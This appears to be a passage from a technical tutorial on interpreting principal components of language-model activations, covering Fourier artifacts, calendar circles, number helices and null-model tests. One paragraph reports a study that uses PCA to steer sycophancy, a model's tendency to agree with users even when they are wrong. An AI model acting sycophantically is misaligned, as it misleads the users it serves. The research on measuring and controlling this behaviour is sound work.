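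(Ku)_s = Σ_r c(r) cos(2πk(s + r)/n) = [Σ_r c(r) cos(2πkr/n)] u_s.

The last step expands the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because c has the same value at r and −r. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of K, whatever c is. Its eigenvalue is the sum in brackets, which is the discrete Fourier transform of c at frequency k. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The wave with k = 0 is constant, and centering removes it.

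The similarity function c thus affects only how much variance each wave has. If similarity declines smoothly with distance, the slowest waves come first. If similarity instead alternates, so that even numbers resemble even numbers and odd numbers resemble odd ones, a wave with a period of two could be PC1.

In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) obtained the same relation for physical systems on grids of any dimension. The principal components correspond to waves that fit the grid, and their eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations.

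On an open scale, such as historical time, items near each end have close neighbors on only one side, so the matrix is not circulant. If similarity declines smoothly with distance, the components are still close to sinusoids. The first component spans about half a wave over the whole scale, as in a random walk.

### Gradients on genetic maps

Population geneticists encountered this problem when they drew principal components as maps. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies from different places and interpreted the gradients across Europe as traces of ancient human expansions. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes the dispute that followed. Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can arise under isolation by distance, where people mostly have children with others who live nearby. Nearby places then have more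 similar gene frequencies than distant ones, and PCA returns waves even if no population migrated as a group.

On a map, the two slowest waves are gradients at right angles to each other. If the sampled region is longer than it is wide, the slowest wave runs along its length, so the direction of PC1 may partly reflect where the researchers collected samples.

A gradient can appear in the map without a migration, and even when there was a migration, the gradient may not follow its direction. François and colleagues simulated the spread of early farmers across Europe, with different amounts of interbreeding with the hunter-gatherers already there. The leading gradients were often perpendicular to the direction of the expansion.

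One remedy is to build the expected effect of distance into the analysis. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines a probabilistic form of PCA with kriging, a technique for modeling measurements that are similar at nearby locations.

### Phantom oscillations from smoothness and shifts

Neuroscientists apply PCA to recordings in which each row is a moment in time. In a 2023 paper, Shinn showed that smoothness in time or space is enough to cause "phantom oscillations", oscillating components that PCA finds in data without any oscillation. Shinn also showed that small shifts between otherwise identical brief signals can cause them. In their commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording compare the effect of smoothness to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and discards fast variation.

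*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts with a short calculation. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

Without shifts, all the responses would be multiples of one curve, and a single component would describe them. The shifts add a second component shaped like the derivative z′, which rises above zero and then dips below it. Larger shifts add components shaped like higher derivatives, which have more turns. Together, these components look like oscillations at increasing frequencies, although each neuron fired only one pulse.

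For a Gaussian pulse of width w and independent shifts with standard deviation s, the second component has about s²/(2w²) times the variance of the first, or about 2% when s is a fifth of w. The same could happen in a transformer if many coordinates of the residual stream responded to one event in the text at slightly different token positions.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) checked for phantom oscillations in a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. Phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. In the network's vectors for proton numbers, the first two components showed periodic structure and a split between even and odd numbers. An even-odd split is the highest frequency possible over whole numbers, so it would have appeared in the last component if smoothness were the cause. This is good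 evidence against smoothness. The result is still compatible with translation symmetry, since the similarity between two vectors could depend on the difference between their proton numbers in a way that alternates.

### Months and years in language statistics

Karkada and colleagues explain the circle of months and the curve of years in language models by the frequencies with which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in a corpus, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The explanation uses the matrix

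Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

whose entries are positive for words that occur together more often than chance would produce. Earlier work showed that word2vec and similar methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of M. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, their Gram matrix before centering equals M. The geometry of the word vectors then follows directly from counts of words.

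The central assumption is translation symmetry. For any two words on the same scale,

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C̃(distance between i and j),

so that March and May, for instance, should co-occur as often as August and October once their individual frequencies are taken into account. In Wikipedia, the entries of M for both months and years declined with distance roughly as an exponential function, exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the distance and σ the correlation length. The fit for years also required adding a constant, which centering removes. For months, Karkada and colleagues add up the exponential over every way around the calendar, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after.

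Let the scale run from −1 to 1. On a closed scale with many items, the components come in sine and cosine pairs with wavenumbers k_n = πn, and both members of a pair have a variance proportional to

2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²).

The same formula gives the variances on an open scale, but the ends change the wavenumbers to

k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n) for odd n,

k_n = nπ/2 + arctan(k_n/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k_n²)) for even n.

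The odd-numbered components are sines, and the even-numbered ones are cosines with their mean subtracted. Because k_n is on both sides of the equations, one has to solve them numerically.

### The random walk as a limiting case

When σ is very large, the first arctangent approaches π/2 and the second approaches zero. Both equations then reduce to k_n = nπ/2, which gives the same waves as a random walk. The variance formula becomes 8/(σπ²n²), which gives the random walk's shares of 6/(π²n²).

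The two cases agree because an exponential is nearly straight over distances much shorter than σ. The squared distance between two items with exponential similarity and separation Δ is 2(1 − exp(−Δ/σ)). Over these short distances it is about 2Δ/σ, so it grows in proportion to the separation, as it does between two points of a random walk.

Solving the equations numerically for several correlation lengths gives the following shares of variance on an open scale with many items:

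| Correlation length as a multiple of the whole scale | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| 1 | 52% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 4% |

Once the correlation length reaches the length of the scale, PC1 accounts for most of the variance. A PC1 share of about 60% in a table of year vectors would therefore be unsurprising even if the years did not form a path through the network.

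The variances follow the 1/n² law because the exponential similarity function has a sharp corner at zero distance. If the function were rounded there, like a bell curve, the variances would fall much faster, and the first few components would account for almost all of the total variance.

### Telling a loop from an arch

These results give a way to tell closed scales from open ones. The table gives the shares for each type, with twelve items and a long correlation length.

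| Component | Closed scale | Open scale |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 31.3% | 61.6% |
| PC2 | 31.3% | 15.7% |
| PC3 | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| PC4 | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| PC5 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| PC6 | 4.2% | 2.1% |

For the open scale, the eigenvalues decrease one by one, the plot of PC1 against PC2 is an arch, and PC1 puts the items in order from one end to the other. For the closed scale, the eigenvalues come in equal pairs and the same plot is a loop. No component can order the items in this case, because each one has to return to its starting value.

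Nearly equal shares of variance for PC1 and PC2 don't prove that a scale is closed. With a correlation length of a tenth of the scale, an open scale gives 19% and 15%, and sampling noise could easily make these look equal. The arch also curls inward, leaving a gap between its ends only about half its width. Statisticians call such a curve a horseshoe, as in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008). It is safer to compare the first and last items directly in the full space. If the months form a closed scale, for example, December should be as similar to January as June is to July.

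When two principal components explain equal variance, they can be rotated within their plane without changing the variance explained, so the month at the top of PC1 is arbitrary. In a perfectly symmetric calendar, April and October could be at opposite ends of PC1 just as easily as January and July. Finding January and July there therefore doesn't show that the model's main calendar axis runs from winter to summer. In real data, small irregularities determine which months are at the ends.

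Twelve months have eleven components after centering, which form five pairs and one unpaired component. The unpaired one alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month, and it has no partner because the matching sine wave is zero at every month. With long correlations, it holds 2.1% of the variance. It doesn't indicate that the model distinguishes odd months from even ones.

A loop made of very few points is weak evidence of a closed scale. Three equally similar items always form an equilateral triangle, which gives two equal eigenvalues even if the items don't lie on a scale. The order of the points is more informative. If direction doesn't matter, n items can be arranged around a circle in (n − 1)!/2 ways, so four seasons would be in the right order by chance one time in three, seven days one time in 360, and twelve months about one time in 20 million. The correct order of the months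 is therefore strong evidence that the vectors contain calendar information, even though the circular shape adds little evidence.

### How well the predictions match real models

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. Plotting pairs of components for the years gave Lissajous curves close to the predicted ones, with kinks at the two world wars. Translation symmetry requires the years to be interchangeable, but the war years are not, because so many articles discuss them.

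The theory predicted the components' frequencies and relative sizes well, but it predicted their overall size less accurately. The real matrix M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. The similarity of a month to itself also didn't fit the exponential. That mismatch doesn't affect the shapes, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry shifts all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

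In the language model Gemma 2 2B, residual stream activations at the last token of prompts such as "In the year 1776" again formed the predicted shapes for months and years. The years had additional structure because Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, and years with the same last digits had similar activations.

Some of the agreement depended on choices that the researchers explain. "May" is also a verb, which pulled its word vector away from the circle, so they left it out when computing the word vectors' components. In Gemma, a prompt that identified the word as a month reduced this distortion as the activations passed through the layers. For the 48 contiguous US states, Gemma's first component mainly separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from names with one. Someone who hadn't checked the token counts could easily have given this component a geographical meaning. The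 researchers omitted it, and the next components varied slowly across the map, as predicted.

### Recovering the circle without the month pairs

If the circle came only from how often months appear near each other, it should disappear when that information is deleted. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They actually left the text alone and changed the counts, setting Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months. This made the corresponding entries of M zero, as if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance.

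With 1,000 dimensions, the word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Their Gram matrix closely matched the original counts between months, even though the calculation had not used those counts.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If many words follow the seasons, a seasonal wave becomes one of the leading eigenvectors of M. The gaps between the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so by the Davis-Kahan bound, changing 144 entries hardly affects this eigenvector.

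A smaller experiment supported this explanation. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, even with the months' own co-occurrences removed. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

Vectors with as many dimensions as words could reproduce every entry of M, including the artificial zeros, but these have only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they capture only the strongest patterns, one of which is the season. The circle is therefore a robust property of the language, and it is unsurprising that models with different architectures all learn it.

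### Curves traced by token position

Token position is another open scale. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated its effect from that of the text by writing each activation as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + remainder,

where μ is the overall mean, pos(t) is the average deviation from it at position t across many texts, and ctx(c) is the average deviation within text c. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the vectors pos(t) traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupied only about 9 to 13 dimensions.

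Song and Zhong proved that smoothness is enough to explain this. They scaled each pos(t) to length 1, computed the Gram matrix and extended it by reflection to avoid artificial jumps at the ends. If this matrix changes smoothly with position, then the k slowest cosine waves approximate it with an error of at most

6D/(8k)^m,

apart from a factor for the number of positions. Here D is the largest m-th-order difference between neighboring entries, so it is small for a smooth matrix. Using more waves reduces the error quickly. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies accounted for 95.4% of the Gram matrix of the unscaled vectors, and the ten lowest for 99.7%.

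The spiral therefore shows little more than that neighboring positions have similar average activations, though this similarity is still informative because the models learned it. The spiral also appeared when BLOOM processed random tokens, so it doesn't depend on meaningful text. But transformers trained on strings of addition problems could lack the smoothness, which suggests that the smoothness comes from the kind of training data.

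The curve's share of the activations differs greatly between models. The size of the positional part relative to the centered activations averaged about 0.8 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. Anyone repeating the measurement should check how much of it comes from the first token, whose massive activation would contribute heavily to pos(1).

Some evidence suggests that attention uses the positional curve. Attention compares tokens through a learned matrix, and Song and Zhong calculated the part of this comparison that depends only on position. In more than 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, this part was largest between a token and itself for over 80% of positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly, so the head gives more weight to recent text. This calculation uses the network's own weights, so it is stronger evidence of use than a PCA plot, but Song and Zhong didn't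 test the effect of changing the curve.

Image models have a two-dimensional version of the same pattern. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separated position from content in two networks that divide an image into a grid of patches. Some of the patterns that attention used to compare positions ran from left to right or top to bottom, and others resembled Fourier waves, but most of the attention signal involved the content of the patches. The network trained with labels had lost much of the second spatial dimension by its middle layers, while DINOv2, trained without labels, kept both, a difference that smoothness across the grid alone would not predict.

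### What a circle says about mechanism

The circle of months reflects a real property of the activations, since their similarity depends on the interval between months and wraps around at the end of the year. It is an artifact when treated as evidence that the network has a circular mechanism, such as adding months by rotating around the circle. Symmetric similarity would produce the same circle without such a mechanism.

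The vectors for the months form a circle in a table of word vectors, even though the table performs no calculations. The circle of months in a language model could also reflect which words occur together, and later layers might or might not use it.

Accurately decoding years from the activations with a linear classifier or regression shouldn't count as independent evidence that the model has a mechanism for timelines, because that accuracy is a consequence of the same symmetry. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover an item's position on a scale by combining the slowest waves, as a Fourier series does. For a one-dimensional scale, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components used.

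Karkada and colleagues do think that models use such geometry, and they cite studies of arithmetic and of how a model determines where to break a line of text. One of these studies, by Feucht and colleagues, found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If that is right, a model can represent the twelve months as a circle and still work out "five months after November" by adding in base 10 instead of using that circle.

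### Number helices and what happens when they change

The best evidence that a model uses waves comes from arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems correctly.

In GPT-J, PC1 of the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 was approximately a straight line. A Fourier transform of the activations for 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modeled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call the version with several circles a generalized helix.

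We would expect parts of this helix from any smooth open scale. Half a cosine wave is almost straight, so a nearly straight PC1 is expected, and a period of 100 is one full wave over the range, like PC2 of a random walk. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about slow waves and included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Smoothness can't explain the strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which make 7 resemble 17 more than smoothness would predict.

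To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as a + b and stored its activation at the token for a. They then ran it on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with a helix fitted to the stored one. If the fit retained the information the model uses, the replacement should raise the score of the answer to the original problem. The table gives this increase at the best layer for each fit. The PCA fit used the first nine principal components, and the polynomial fit used powers of a up to the ninth.

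| Task | Original activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the original activation, compared with 73% for PCA. It did this with fewer nonzero components, because the sine wave with a period of 2 is zero at every whole number. The polynomial, which can reproduce almost any slow curve but not the fast waves, had only 37% of the effect. The model must therefore be using the periods that smoothness cannot explain.

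Two further results make an overly flexible fit an unlikely explanation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect on the answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's dimensions from the activation, performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the whole activation.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add numbers as one adds angles on a clock. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two addends, a and b, to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, a helix for the sum, fitted with nine functions, reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did. This supports the claim that the model represents the sum as a helix,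 but it is less direct evidence for the steps that produce it.

The helix only partly describes how these models represent numbers. PCA did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so for those tasks the leading components must contain useful information that the helix leaves out. On division by 5, the polynomial did as well as the helix, as one might expect because the task depends mostly on a number's approximate size.

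## How to test whether a component reflects real structure

Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the number helix and measured the effect on the models' answers, because the helix's shape alone could not show that the models use it. Many claims about components are weaker, such as that a direction is more than noise, would reappear in new data, or tracks a concept. Each claim needs its own test, and a component can pass one test and fail the others. For example, the direction that massive activations produce is very stable but contains almost no information about what a text means.

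### Parallel analysis

The Marchenko-Pastur edge assumes the same noise level in every direction. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, takes its threshold from the data instead. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes the usual version:

1. Center the data matrix and compute its eigenvalues.
2. Shuffle the values within each column, using a different random order for every column. Each coordinate keeps its mean and variance, but any remaining correlation between coordinates is accidental.
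3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Keep PC1 if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile, often the 95th, of the largest shuffled eigenvalues. Compare PC2 with the second-largest ones, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

The method works because a direction that involves many coordinates adds little to the variance of each one. In the earlier example with 400 samples in 4,096 dimensions, a real direction with a variance of 11 gave PC1 an eigenvalue of 22.3. That direction adds about 0.002 to the variance of a typical coordinate, so the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data stays near the noise edge of 17.6 and PC1 passes. Dobriban proved that parallel analysis keeps components clearly above the noise and rejects those clearly below it. The proof assumes independent rows, many dimensions and components that each involve many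 coordinates.

Activations can violate all of these assumptions except the one about the number of dimensions. Suppose 100 activations lie on a line along the first coordinate axis. Shuffling the values of that coordinate across activations leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged, so parallel analysis finds no components. If we rotate the line by 45 degrees, two coordinates become perfectly correlated. Shuffling now breaks the correlation and roughly halves the largest eigenvalue, so parallel analysis finds one component, even though we only rotated the data.

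Rotating the residual stream can change how many components parallel analysis keeps, even when it doesn't change what the network does. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applied such rotations to five small language models. When the activations were only centered, their eigenvalues stayed the same, but the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. In the main experiment, which also standardized the coordinates, the count typically changed by 2 from a median of 39. Repeating the analysis with new shuffles and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts. A count of 39 is therefore reasonable evidence for dozens of components, but not for exactly 39.

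Karasan proved that no method that builds its comparison data from the activations alone can remove the correlations while keeping the values in each coordinate and treating all rotations alike. Gaussian noise with the same total variance treats all rotations alike, but it assumes equal noise in every direction.

A very large PC1 causes a different error in parallel analysis, because shuffling turns its variance into noise that can hide smaller components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this shadowing. Dobriban's rough formula implies that, with 10,000 rows and 4,096 dimensions, parallel analysis can miss any component with less than about 0.07% of PC1's variance. If PC1 holds 97% of the total variance, this could hide a component with 2% of the remaining variance. One remedy is to remove each component after finding it,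 then test the rest again.

Parallel analysis can also keep too many components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites an early comparison on small simulated data sets in which about 65% of the method's errors were overestimates. With activations, dependent rows are a likely cause. In the earlier example, 80 documents with random offsets produced about 80 false signals. Parallel analysis would keep all of them, because shuffling individual tokens destroys the offsets. Shuffling whole documents within each coordinate would preserve the offsets and remove this error.

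### Why a trajectory passes anyway

We learn almost nothing about a trajectory from parallel analysis. Shuffling each coordinate destroys the order of the rows as well as the correlations between coordinates, so a trajectory's leading eigenvalues can exceed those of its shuffled copies just because neighboring points are similar.

When the random walk with 32 points is in a space with very many dimensions, the shuffled points are all about equally far apart, so each of their 31 components holds about 3.2% of the variance. The walk's own first four components hold 61%, 15%, 7% and 4%. The first three easily pass the shuffle test and the fourth is close to the limit, although the walk's steps are independent. Any other smooth path through many dimensions would pass for the same reason.

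Hamilton and colleagues simulated 100 unrelated series, some of which wandered like random walks. Over 100 time points, three components appeared to explain 38% of the variance. Testing what remains after removing the leading components doesn't reliably reveal that the series are unrelated. Onatski and Wang found that standard tests often indicated no random-walk behavior in the remainder, which makes it look as if a few common factors had caused all the wandering.

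### Matching the null model to the claim

A null model is simulated or shuffled data that keeps the generic properties of the real data but lacks the claimed structure. Parallel analysis uses the wrong null model for a trajectory because it discards smoothness, the property most likely to mislead.

| Claim | Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates vary together more than chance would produce | Shuffle each coordinate independently | The values in each coordinate | Correlations between coordinates, and the order of rows |
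| A trajectory differs from a sum of unrelated steps | Give each step a random direction | The length of every step, in order | Relations between the steps' directions |
| The order of a trajectory's steps matters | Shuffle the steps and add them up again | Every step vector, and both ends of the path | The order of the steps |
| Ordered data rotate or oscillate in a way that smoothness cannot explain | Generate smooth surrogate data | Means, and covariances across time, coordinates and conditions | Any structure beyond those |
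| A component separates two classes of input | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search | The activations and their components | The link between activations and labels |
| Training produced the component | Use the same network with random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned |

Random directions suit the second test only if the real steps spread over many dimensions. Otherwise, the analyst should draw the random steps from a distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. It helps to run both trajectory tests, as the step-shuffling results for text compression showed, because one concerns the number of components and the other the order of the steps.

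These comparisons needn't take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that if the real result exceeds all B null results, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). Twenty null data sets are therefore enough for a p-value below 0.05.

Smooth surrogate data come from neuroscience, where Elsayed and Cunningham developed them to test patterns in the activity of many neurons. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points keeps the data's dimensionality but loses their smoothness, and shuffling experimental conditions keeps the smoothness but loses the dimensionality, whereas the surrogates keep both. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used them to test whether rotating patterns of activity were stronger than the data's means and correlations would predict.

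In surrogate data for a language model, layers could replace time points and prompts could replace conditions. Such surrogates might have shown that smoothness alone could produce the rotations reported for Llama's coordinates. But they can't test PC1's share of the variance, because they keep the covariance across coordinates and so have about the same principal components as the real data.

A negative result can also come from having too few signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared recordings with 1,000 surrogate data sets. The rotation in the neural activity was significant, but not when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle signals.

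### Is the direction stable?

The simplest test of stability is to split the data in half, run PCA on each half and compare the results. Because components with similar variances can mix, it is safer to compare whole subspaces, using principal angles. Let V and W be matrices whose columns are the first k components from each half. The singular values of

VᵀW

are the cosines of the k principal angles. If all the angles are near zero, the two subspaces are nearly the same. For unrelated three-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, all three angles would be within a few degrees of 90.

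The split also gives an estimate of how accurate a single component is. Suppose the estimate from each half differs from the true direction by an angle θ, and the two errors are unrelated. In a high-dimensional space, the errors are then nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two estimates is about cos²θ. A cosine of 0.44 would mean that each estimate is about 48 degrees from the true direction.

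The analyst should split the data into halves by independent units such as documents, prompts or roles. Splitting by document would expose the 80 false signals from the earlier example. If tokens from the same document ended up in both halves, the halves would share that document's random offset and the false signals would appear to replicate.

A bootstrap repeatedly draws rows at random with replacement, usually as many as the original sample had, and recomputes the components each time. It measures how much the angles vary and can reuse stored activations. But every bootstrap sample contains many of the original rows, along with their noise, so agreement with the original components is weaker evidence than agreement between separate halves of the data.

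Repeating the analysis without the first token and with another scaling is also useful. Llama-3.1-8B's PC1 would easily have passed a split-half test, even though it came almost entirely from the first position. Changing the scaling gives the coordinates different units, which makes directions awkward to compare. It is better to check whether the same tokens still have similar scores, up to a change of sign across the whole component.

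### Choosing a component by its labels

Researchers often look through many components for one that separates two kinds of input, such as true and false statements. If they then report the separation on the same data, the result is circular, because they chose the component for that separation.

Suppose someone records activations for 100 prompts, half from each of two classes, and examines ten components in each of 32 layers. If none of the 320 components is related to the classes and their scores are independent, about 16 will correlate with the class labels at the 5% significance level. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.3. That component would rank a random member of one class above a random member of the other about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

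*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that principal components can correlate with a property of the text even in a version of BERT with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network, averaged each sentence's activations and applied PCA at every layer. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 reaches that level, and the researchers didn't expect these results to survive correction.

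One way to test a component chosen for how well it separates the labels is to measure the separation on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Another is to shuffle the labels many times, repeating the entire search each time and recording the best separation found. The best separation with the real labels should exceed nearly all of these. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the component would not account for the fact that it was selected to fit the real labels.

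In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used PCA to control sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They applied PCA to the differences within 200 pairs of prompts, then searched 16 to 28 combinations of layer and number of components for the one that best separated sycophantic from honest prompts. The best combinations had AUC scores (the ranking measure used above) of 0.83 to 0.94. These scores probably overestimate the separation, because each is the best result of a search that apparently used the same pairs.

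The main result doesn't depend on those scores. Chen and colleagues tested the chosen subspaces by using them to change the models' behavior on three other data sets. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the intervention's strength had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with the intended change. Although the circular search could make the subspace look better at separating prompts, it could not by itself produce this effect on new data.

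### Did training produce it?

A component can separate classes in new data even if the network has learned nothing about them. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, and random weights pass some of that difference on to later layers. In the random BERT, a simple classifier predicted sentiment with better-than-trivial accuracy on held-out sentences. The relevant baseline is therefore the accuracy in an untrained network, which can be well above chance.

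*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared three trained models with copies that had random weights, searching each for small groups of raw coordinates that respond to particular concepts. Average detection scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in the random copies. With a threshold of 0.75, the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B had no detectable features among 175 candidates, but the random copy of Mistral 7B had 11.

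*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and found that written descriptions of the autoencoders' features predicted where those features were active about as well for randomized networks as for trained ones. The randomized networks included one with new embeddings and one that kept the trained embeddings. The second is a stricter control for claims about later layers, because it retains what the embeddings learned in training.

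Even a component that disappears when the weights are random may be unrelated to the claimed concept, since massive activations disappear too.

### Removing, adding and patching

Let v be a direction of length 1, and let m be the average of v · x over many activations x. Three interventions can test whether the network uses v:

- Removing: x → x − (v · x − m)v gives every activation the average score.
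- Adding: x → x + αv pushes every activation by the same amount α.
- Patching: x_A → x_A + (v · x_B − v · x_A)v gives input A the score that input B had.

Removing a component v from the activations tests whether the output depends on differences along v. Adding a multiple of v tests whether a push in that direction has the predicted effect, but a strong push can create activations that never occur naturally. Patching replaces input A's score on v with the score from another real input, B, and tests whether the output for A becomes more like the output for B, as predicted.

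Any large change to an activation may disrupt the network, so these experiments need controls that make equally large changes in random directions. When the experiment adds a vector, the control can add a random vector of the same length. Removing a component is harder to match because directions differ in how much variance they hold. In GPT-2, PC1 held about 97% of the variance, while an average direction among 768 holds 0.13%, so removing PC1 moves a typical activation about 27 times as far as removing a random direction. Delisle and Tan's comparison with a random direction therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from the size of the change. A matched control would move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as removing PC1 does.

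Random directions lie mostly where activations vary little, and the network may respond unusually to large changes along them. A second control can use directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, so that the changes are closer to how activations normally vary.

Testing only the leading components would miss some of what a network uses. For small changes, the typical effect of a direction on an output is

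√λ × |g · v|,

where λ is the variance along v and g is the gradient of the output, which measures its sensitivity to each coordinate. A direction with a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.1 has a typical effect of 1. A direction with a variance of 0.04 and a sensitivity of 50 has a typical effect of 10. PCA measures the variance but not the sensitivity, and later weights can greatly amplify a small signal.

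A network may use a direction even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which other parts of a network compensate for the removed part. Patching can also have an effect along a direction the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that the first of two coordinates tracks the input but later layers don't use it, while the second is always zero but would strongly affect the output if it weren't. Inputs A and B have activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Patching B's score into A along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −2), which changes the output only because the second coordinate is no longer zero. PCA would return (1, 0) for these data, and patching along that direction would correctly have no effect.

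### Removing the top component at a "critical layer"

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, studied layers whose activations differ sharply from those of neighboring layers. These layers also tended to matter most when the researchers fine-tuned a model on a new task. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they applied PCA to the last token's activations on multiple-choice questions, removed the leading component and let the model continue its answer.

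The responses kept their meaning in 87% of cases. In 62% of cases the change was in a formulaic part of the response, such as a generic opening, in 21% the model reworded the answer in some other way, and in 17% the response was identical to the original. This is good evidence that the component with the most variance at this layer affected the format of the answers more than their content.

Removing the top three components had a larger effect in the examples Liu and colleagues present. The model began to give and assess a rationale for each option, and removing the top ten changed little more. They conclude that PC2 and PC3 help turn reasons into a conclusion. The evidence for this is weaker because it consists of examples rather than percentages, and because PC1 was also removed in those runs. Removing only PC2 and PC3 would separate their effect from PC1's.

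The same removals at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. That comparison controls for the choice of layer but not direction. Equally large changes in random directions at layer 12 would show whether any disturbance to that layer makes the model start explaining its options.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues combined several of these tests in their study of role vectors. PC1 ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The roles' alignment with PC1 was similar in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for later components. For PC2, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. For PC3, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's PC3 was nearly unrelated to theirs. An interpretation of PC3 in one model therefore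 shouldn't be extended to the others.

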